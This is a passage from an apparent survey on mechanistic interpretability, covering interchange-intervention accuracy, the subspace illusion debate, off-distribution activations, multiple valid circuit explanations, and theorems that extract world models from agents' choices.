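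*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a score for abstractions and acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass. It relies on three partial safeguards: grouping the original variables without overlap, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The 2025 theorem already covers interventions on several variables, so the last safeguard would not block its construction. Grouping the variables without overlap would block it, but for neural networks this would also exclude the rotations that are often needed to find anything.

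### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their minimal definition of implementation. As with the odd equality circuit, they think the control that a contrived map provides is enough for implementation. If we only wanted to explain one fixed behavior of one network at one moment, it is hard to see what more we would need.

In practice, we usually see only a small sample of a network's behavior and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Often we can't say exactly which inputs belong to the task. For these purposes, Geiger and colleagues say, the alignment has to rely on the representations the network itself uses. They don't think one restriction, such as linearity, will suit every system and task.

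This position is consistent, but it lowers the value of a perfect IIA obtained with an unrestricted map. By the theorem, a network that meets the other four assumptions and gives the right answers implements every algorithm for the task, so we learn nothing from the swaps that we could not have learned from its behavior. Geiger and colleagues see a parallel with theorems that let us infer internal structure from competent behavior, because those theorems also do not specify how the structure maps onto the system's parts.

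## When a high score comes from the wrong mechanism

The triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues depends on very flexible alignment maps, but a swap along a single direction can also produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. The direction may work through a normally inactive part of the network, the swap may create activations that no input produces, or the test inputs may be too few to distinguish between hypotheses.

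### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network that outputs its input. For an input x, its three hidden units h1, h2 and h3 hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Only h3 carries the input to the output, because h1 has no effect on the output and h2, which could affect it, is 0 for every input.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If we instead swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), the diagonal between h1 and h2, the swap splits the difference of 4 in h1 equally, adding 2 to both h1 and h2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1, which is also 5. For any pair, the swap sets h2 to half the difference between source and base, and the output rule doubles it. IIA is therefore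 100% for the claim that this direction holds the number, even though the swap leaves h3 unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It has the same geometry as the spurious link between gender and verbs.

They looked for it in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. The variable was again whether the giver is the first or second person named. They used DAS to learn one direction for this variable at each of two sites in layer 8. One site was the MLP, which processes each word position separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The other site was the residual stream, the running total that all components read from and add to.

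The MLP has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a remainder. They made a similar but approximate split for the residual stream, based on what three important attention heads read from it. They argue that removing the disconnected part of a genuine direction should make little difference.

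| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

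At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and above that it favors the wrong one. The MLP direction lost most of its effect in this check, while the residual-stream direction kept most of it. Testing on new inputs did not expose the problem, because these results already come from sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

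The MLP might really contain two subspaces that carry the name position and normally cancel out, in which case the swap would reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that nearly exact cancellation would be common. They expect to find similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

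Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can reject a good direction. In the small network, the output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1). The part of h3 along this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 loses 80% of its effect, although both sides regard it as the obvious carrier of the number.

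This result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, and they say that rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss larger. But in this network, rescaling removes the loss, and the output is exactly 5. The same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). Without rescaling, that direction loses only 60% of its effect, less than h3 does. The check therefore doesn't single out the right direction in the small network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part has 768 dimensions instead of one.

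Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that the network can be described as copying its input in two ways, much as x − x + x does, and that the swap reveals something about how the network represents the number. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They concede that the distinction in the small network is artificial, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can give (1, 1, 0) the role of h3. But they reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that different components of a language model seem to do different jobs.

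The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that a 50% loss of preference can be a very small change, since a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would qualify. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP result is not a case of high IIA. It shows that the mechanism can occur in a real model, but the perfect, misleading score comes from the small network.

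Makelov and colleagues report stronger effects for facts in GPT-2 XL, where intervening along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this tested little more than the hypothesis "return the source's answer", and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

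In the table above, each learned direction has a larger effect than the whole set of activations that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens. When we divide a change in activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

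Suppose the source and base differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The extra 0.21 comes from moving the second coordinate, which the input never changes.

DAS usually trains a direction to make the predicted output as probable as possible, which rewards this overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the overshoot on 90 tasks and 14 language models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median for each model was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the full effect. When they started from the same directions but trained them to match the full effect, the results typically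 differed from it by about 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no clear effect, either alone or together with a second part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. DAS can also inflate IIA. At 8,800 locations, its accuracy was significantly higher than that of copying the whole state, with a median of 33% compared with 16%.

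Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state next to every learned effect. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned effect is 46.7% and the whole-state effect is −8%, which supports the suspicion that the network itself doesn't produce the learned effect. But exceeding the whole-state effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful does so too, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The lack of an excess isn't proof that a direction is right either, because (1, 1, 0) in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces at a site, and researchers still dispute which directions should be called representations.

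### Activations that no input produces

The swap along (1, 1, 0) reveals the wrong mechanism because it sets h2 to 2, while every input sets h2 to 0. But states that no input produces aren't always a problem. Swapping h3 also creates one, (1, 0, 5), because h1 and h3 are normally equal. This is harmless because h1 doesn't affect the output, and interchange interventions depend on such new combinations.

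Swaps create such states easily. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. They prove that this can happen with nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, on real models, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

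In one constructed example, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B. An experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B state, which changes the network's answer to A. For one of the two class-B inputs, the answer changes only because the intervention turns on a hidden unit that is off for every natural input. The intervention looks successful but doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A.

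One possible check is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states and see whether the answer is still A. In this example the answer is no longer A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect was artificial. But the check is too strict, because it also cancels the change for the other class-B input, where the answer changes through a unit that class-A inputs do use.

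An unfamiliar state can also have no visible effect in the test but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

Researchers have started to use the first of these checks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, measures how far each swapped activation lies from the average, relative to the natural spread. It flags distances above 2, and it labels a flagged activation as potentially harmful if the swap's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Natural activations with many dimensions typically lie much further than 2 from their average on this measure, so we also need to know how often this cutoff would flag them.

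Another approach is to compare two positions in the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how the language model Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in words. Interventions at two adjacent positions pushed activations about equally far from their usual values, but only those at the first position had a large effect on the stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the effect could still come from a normally inactive pathway that exists only at the first position.

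Avoiding such states during the search may be better. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for swapped activations that differ from the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In the Alpaca experiment on price ranges, a small penalty reduced the difference without lowering IIA. In simulated data with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes not used in training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller differences reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

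*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces that vary as independently of each other as possible, without considering the effects of swaps. If two subspaces are independent, any combination of their values can occur naturally. This criterion would exclude (1, 1, 0), whose value is determined by h3. But the method would also have difficulty separating h3 from h1, since they are always equal, and many variables that a network uses are correlated in its data.

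### Inputs that always change together

Correlated inputs can make a wrong hypothesis pass even when all the activations are natural. For example, a network might have two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit copies X1, another copies X2, and the output copies the first hidden unit, so X2 has no effect on the output. If the inputs are always equal, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

A researcher proposes a high-level model with one input, an intermediate variable that copies it, and an output that copies the intermediate variable. They align the input with X2 and the intermediate variable with the hidden unit that copies X1. On both available inputs, the high-level model correctly predicts every value and the result of every intervention on the intermediate variable. For instance, if we set the intermediate variable and the hidden unit to 1 on the input (0, 0), both models output 1.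 The high-level model is a valid abstraction on these inputs, yet it wrongly identifies X2 as the cause of the output.

The input (1, 0) exposes the mistake, because the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. If X1 and X2 never differ, the abstraction is acceptable for predicting outputs, but it is still wrong about which input the network uses. Many useful explanations hold only for a narrow range of inputs, and they should state the condition, which here is that X1 equals X2. Where possible, researchers should also include test inputs in which variables that normally change together take different values.

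Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for verb agreement. In one benchmark, the paired sentences differ in both the noun and its number, as with "minister" and "senators", so an effect attributed to number might come from the noun. They built new pairs in which only the number changes, and DAS still exceeded the full effect of the input by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. They note that even the new pairs can't separate the idea of plural from the plural form of the word.

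### Several explanations that all pass

When there are few possible inputs, many explanations can pass even an exhaustive test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms built from simpler logic gates and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They found this many without using rotations or non-linear maps, since they assigned variables only to whole neurons.

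A search for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behavior by themselves, found 85 perfect ones. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

The problem grew with network size. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

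Not all of these explanations conflict in a way that matters. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two locations as two incompatible explanations, but a network can copy a variable from one layer to the next, so swaps may succeed in both. The stronger result is that different algorithms passed in the same network, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Causal scrubbing tests this, but IIA doesn't.

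Different circuits may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a sequence of words or word fragments, and varied how common these were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare items contained different connections, as though the models had specialized mechanisms for each.

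When Makou and colleagues ran the circuits on the other items, most of the differences proved irrelevant. Connections found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance, and activations could be swapped between common and rare items. To make sure these tests could detect real specialization, they also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests did find separate mechanisms in those networks. Running every circuit on every condition is therefore a better check than comparing circuit diagrams.

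### When two explanations count as the same

To count a network's explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule, two descriptions with different wording or diagrams can be the same explanation. Two algorithms that both fit one network are still different if another network implements only one of them.

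Nobody can examine every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity, which compares two networks without first identifying their algorithms:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
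3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat the procedure many times.

If the networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble its own variant more closely about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If each always resembles its own variant more closely, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

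Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming who receives something, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. There were exceptions. Pythia-160M, for example, was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and they aren't sure why.

Congruity alone can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the same network, such as those for XOR, because it compares networks rather than descriptions. A researcher could build a reference network for each algorithm and check which one the original network resembles more closely. The method also requires knowing in advance which components don't matter for the task, so a mistake in finding the circuit would carry over into the score.

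## Turning a model inferred from behavior into a testable hypothesis

So far, each hypothesis came from a researcher's analysis of the task. For an agent, a hypothesis may also come from its behavior. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a researcher can compute a world model from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a range of multi-step goals. A world model obtained this way, without access to the agent's activations, is an extracted model. It can suggest a hypothesis for an intervention test, but it lacks some of what the test needs.

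### Either-or goals

The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. The agent sees the current state and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

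Suppose a robot's step forward from a certain square succeeds with probability P, which the researcher wants to find out. The researcher gives the robot the goal of doing either of two things:

- Press the green button, then try the step 10 times and succeed at most k times.
- Press the red button, then try the step 10 times and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence how many of the steps succeed, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier outcome. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

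| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 3, the median number of successes in ten attempts, so the researcher estimates P as 3/10, or 0.3. This only requires knowing which button the robot presses first for each k. The estimate is rough, since a robot would also switch at 3 if P were 0.35, but more attempts make it more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

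### How accurate the extracted model is

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the button adds one more, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. The bound would be the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if the guarantee extended to depth 901.

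This is a worst case. With 50 attempts and P = 0.3, the chance of at most k successes is 0.45 for k = 14 and 0.57 for k = 15. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't choose the worse button in either case, so it must switch at exactly 15, which gives an estimate of 15/50, or 0.3. But the bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005. A competent agent may therefore know little about unlikely transitions.

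Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The goals offered a choice between succeeding several times in a row and failing several times in a row. If P is 0.3, for example, three failures in a row (0.34) are likelier than one success (0.30), but four failures (0.24) are not. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error of the extracted probabilities was:

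| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, since even 10,000 steps give an agent only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well when their average failure rate was low. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance on the either-or goals and allows agents to choose at random.

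The agents in the experiment were also model-based. Each built an explicit world model from its experience and used it to choose actions, but the extraction procedure had access only to the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model we already know is there. For agents not designed around a model, the support comes from the theorem.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

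The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also considered myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals they must achieve with their next action. They proved that no procedure can bound even one transition probability from such an agent's choices.

A myopic agent only needs to know which action is best. If all actions are equally likely to lead to the target, any choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 0.01 or 0.99. The agent's choice therefore shows at most that one action is no worse than another. An either-or goal reveals more because the agent must compare an unknown probability with a known value, which the researcher sets through k.

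### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the true state. For agents that may choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two buttons for every k and reveal nothing. In the example with 50 attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.11 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also proved that the simpler goals, with successes in a row or failures in a row, are enough for agents that don't randomize.

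The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, without knowing that it has finished. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press, and Cifuentes notes that this takes only some arithmetic with P. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and it might also fail if slow agents were penalized.

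Nayebi instead asks the agent to bet on whether a certain event will be observed after a given history and a planned series of actions. An even bet shows only whether the event is more likely than not, so an optimal agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi proved that even bets can't in general identify an agent's predictions, but that the predictions become identifiable if the agent must choose between betting on the event and a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

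*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the environment restarts from time to time, so a researcher can recreate a history and question the agent again. Accepting a history that leads to nearly the same belief about the hidden state, rather than requiring an exact match, adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

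### From a table to a hypothesis

The original procedure produces a table of probabilities. For the experiment's environment, the table has 2,000 entries, one for each combination of 20 states, 5 actions and 20 next states. We can write it as a causal model of the environment, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. A high-level model of the agent must instead take a history and a goal and output an action, as the agent does.

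The table also leaves out any steps between its inputs and its output. If a state records whether a door is open and whether a light is on, the table gives the chance of each combination. It generally can't show whether the door affects the light or the light affects the door, as Richens and colleagues point out about variables of this kind. Nayebi proved that even with the exact probabilities, we generally can't determine what would have happened after a different action, such as whether a robot that slipped while stepping left would also have slipped if it had stepped right.

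To turn the table into a hypothesis about the agent, we have to add a decision procedure and name its intermediate variables, which could include the predicted next state or each option's chance of success. The agent's behavior does not determine what these variables are.

For example, when the agents in the experiment choose between r successes in a row and m failures in a row, they calculate Pʳ and (1 − P)ᵐ and choose the larger. A different agent could store only the number log(1 − P)/log P and choose the successes whenever r/m is smaller than that number. The two agents make the same choice for every r and m, apart from ties, so the procedure extracts the same probability from both. But the second agent has no variable for the probability of either run.

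Swaps can distinguish such hypotheses. Suppose a robot can reach a room through a left or a right corridor. From the hall, its chance of getting through is 0.8 on the left and 0.5 on the right. From the lobby, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3. The robot goes left from both places. With the hall as the base and the lobby as the source, the possible intermediate variables lead to these predictions:

| Variable swapped | Result of the swap | Predicted choice |
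|---|---|---|
| Chance on the left | 0.4 on the left, 0.5 on the right | Right |
| Difference between the chances | Left ahead by 0.1 | Left |
| Starting place | 0.4 on the left, 0.3 on the right | Left |
| Chosen corridor | Left | Left |

If the robot goes right after the swap, this is evidence that the network has a separate variable for the chance on the left. We would need other pairs of inputs to tell the other three apart. For instance, we would need a source input in which the robot goes right for a different goal to tell the starting place from the chosen corridor.

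### What theorems about behavior leave open

Geiger and colleagues discuss other theorems for inferring internal structure from competent behavior. They accept that these theorems narrow down the kinds of agents we need to consider. But the theorems don't restrict how the inferred structure maps onto the agent's internal states, or show how the agent represents anything. The same is true of the 2025 theorem, which Geiger and colleagues do not discuss. Richens and colleagues say that it proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

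Geiger and colleagues give as one example the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), often summarized as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a policy counts as a model under the theorem even if it always takes the same action. Their own theorem avoids this problem because the extracted model has to predict how the environment changes.

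Geiger and colleagues compare these theorems with the triviality theorem, since both infer internal structure from correct behavior. But under the triviality theorem every algorithm fits, whereas the extraction procedure returns one set of probabilities, which could be wrong if the agent is less competent than assumed. The procedure is also the same for every agent. Richens and colleagues see this as an advantage over probes, because researchers train a probe separately for each agent, so the probe may itself contain part of the model.

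Even so, the network doesn't have to represent an extracted probability in any single run. The researcher infers it by comparing the agent's responses to several goals. With 50 attempts, finding one probability takes up to about 50 questions, or about six with an efficient search. For each question, the network only has to choose the right button.

### Variables that never change

Suppose we have chosen a decision procedure and want to test whether the network contains the table itself. The high-level model now has a variable P, the chance that the step forward from a certain square succeeds, which is 0.3. An interchange intervention would copy the value of P from a source into a base. But if the environment never changes, P is 0.3 on every input, so every swap replaces 0.3 with 0.3 and the high-level model always predicts that the output won't change.

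A location that doesn't affect the network's output would therefore score an IIA of 100%, as long as the high-level model matches the agent's ordinary choices. DAS would score a subspace that stores P no higher than one that does nothing. We also couldn't tell which activations would represent P = 0.6, because P never has that value in a real run. The nested swaps that Geiger and colleagues describe, which copy a value from a run that already contains a swap, don't help here because P doesn't depend on any other variable.

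The problem arises because an agent that learned about a fixed environment during training probably stores that knowledge in its weights, which are the same for every input. In a causal model of the network, the weights are part of the rules that compute the activations, so swapping activations can't change them.

One solution is to test quantities that the agent would compute from the table. For example, the chance of getting through the left corridor from the robot's current position is 0.8 in the hall and 0.4 in the lobby, so we can swap one value for the other. If the swaps have the predicted effects, that is evidence that the agent computes this chance. It doesn't show that the agent computes it from a general world model, because the network might have learned a separate chance for each combination of place and goal.

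A stricter test would use many goals that depend on the same corridor. If the agent has one shared variable for the chance of getting through, lowering it should affect the agent's choices for all of these goals as the table predicts, but not its choices for goals that don't depend on the corridor. A subspace that stores the answer for only one goal would fail this test.

### Agents that learn during an episode

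Another solution is to study agents whose environment varies, so that they must learn how it works as they go. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that face one of several environments without knowing which. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, any agent close enough to optimal in both must have different memory contents in that state depending on which environment it is in. The agent chooses its action using only its memory and goal, so identical memories would lead to identical choices.

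Nayebi proved a similar result for bets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening after one history and a 20% chance after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way each time. It will win half its bets on average, when it could have won 80%.

Yamin and colleagues also proved that a decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to estimate each action's value for a suitable set of simple goals. This condition is stronger than good performance on the original task.

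They tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal is to reach the end of one arm. In some episodes the up and down controls are reversed, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, less than the 50% it could get by guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Two recurrent agents succeeded in 75% and 78%.

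When the recurrent agents first reached the fork, a probe of their memory could not detect whether the controls were reversed. After they had tried one arm and returned, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the next position at the fork from an agent's memory and chosen action. For one recurrent agent, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome.

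These results show that the memory contains the information, but they don't show how the agent uses it. We could also do a swap in ForkWorld. The base would be an episode with normal controls and the goal at the upper end, and the source would be one with reversed controls and the goal at the lower end. An agent that knows the controls presses "up" at the fork in both episodes. If we copy only the part of the memory that is supposed to record the controls from the source into the base, the agent should act as though its controls were reversed and press "down". If that part actually stores the action the agent is about to take, the agent will still press "up".

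Copying the whole memory would be less informative because it might transfer other things from the source, such as the goal or the planned action. Also, if base and source had the same goal, a change of action would be unsurprising, since the memory and the goal together determine what the agent does.

Interchange interventions can only test the parts of a world model that vary between episodes. In ForkWorld, only one fact about the controls varies. The grid layout is the same in every episode, so a swap can't show whether the agent has a model of it.

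### Changing the weights

A researcher could test knowledge that never varies by intervening on the weights. The theory of causal abstraction covers this through interventionals, which can replace the rule that computes an activation. For example, we might try to change the weights so that the agent treats the left corridor as having a 0.4 chance of success from the hall instead of 0.8. The high-level model would predict which choices should change.

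It is hard to know which weights would represent 0.4, because there is no source run to copy them from. One could train a copy of the agent further in an environment that differs only in that corridor, then transfer some of the changed weights to the original. The base and source would then be environments instead of inputs, so the score would have to be defined over pairs of environments. But the extra training might also change how the agent makes decisions, and then a change in its choices would not show that the weights store the probability.

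### Is the test circular?

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to how interpretability researchers often argue that an agent has a world model. The researchers' evidence is that changing the agent's internal representation of the world makes it act as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues say that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well under enough interventions must have learned a causal world model, so this argument risks assuming its conclusion.

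This is a good reason not to assume consistency in a theorem, and Richens and colleagues want to derive the world model from competence alone. But an experiment doesn't have to assume consistency either. With the network's weights frozen, a swap can fail to produce the predicted output, as swaps of the first object's identity did in the equality task, so the test can reject a hypothesis even when the behavior fits it. A positive result would come close to establishing a world model, which is the purpose of the test rather than a weakness.

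The interventions also differ. The 2024 theorem is about agents that perform well when the environment changes, whereas a swap changes only the agent's activations. A robot might respond to swaps exactly as its world model predicts, yet keep choosing a blocked corridor because its input contains no information about the blockage.

The objection is stronger when the procedure itself makes consistency likely or certain, as can happen with interchange intervention training, a very flexible alignment map, or a variable that never changes.

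## Telling the agent's own model from the true environment

The extraction procedure uses only an agent's choices, so our assumptions about the agent determine what the resulting table describes. To recover the environment's true transition probabilities, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well in the real environment. They also point out that the same procedure recovers something like the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent does well as judged by its own beliefs.

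### One table, two readings

Call the agent's own model M. The second assumption is that, for every goal up to depth n,

chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance according to M

This is the original assumption with M in place of the real environment. The theorem and its error bound stay the same, except that the bound now limits the distance between the extracted table and M.

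Suppose a robot's model M gives a step on ice a 90% chance of success, when the real chance is 60%. Asked to bet on 50 steps, the robot will bet that more than 40 will succeed, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 50. The procedure returns about 0.9, which is a good estimate of M but a poor estimate of the environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the environment, because this robot fails far too often to meet the first assumption.

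The second reading assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so the extracted table can't be evidence that the model exists. Savage's theorem in decision theory has a similar limit. It shows that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules of rationality chooses as if maximizing expected value under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that we might be able to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Their assumption is weaker than Savage's, since it allows planning mistakes and doesn't require the agent to rank all its options. But it still needs independent support, which a test on the agent's activations could provide.

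If both assumptions hold, the two models must be nearly the same, because the procedure returns a single number that must be close to both the real chance and the agent's estimate. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, that number is within 0.075 of each for any probability, so the two differ by at most 0.15, and by less for deeper goals. For a very capable agent, it therefore hardly matters which model we use as the hypothesis, and we can tell the two apart only if the agent makes errors.

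However, errors can have other causes. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn an accurate model but plan badly with it, in which case the procedure could underestimate what the agent knows.

### A door with two lamps

A small example shows what swaps can add. An agent has to get into a room, either through a door or by another route. The door opens with probability 0.8 if the lamp above it is red and 0.45 if the lamp is blue. The agent sees the lamp and the other route's probability of success, which is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so there are eight possible inputs.

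The agent's network estimates the door's chance from the lamp, stores the estimate in one internal variable, and chooses the door if the estimate is higher than the route's chance. The estimate is 0.45 for blue, but for red it is 0.6 instead of 0.8. As shorthand, we can say that the agent believes 0.6 for red.

| Chance on the other route | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp, best choice | Door | Door | Door | Door |
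| Red lamp, agent's choice | Door | Door | Door | Route |
| Blue lamp, best choice and agent's choice | Door | Door | Route | Route |

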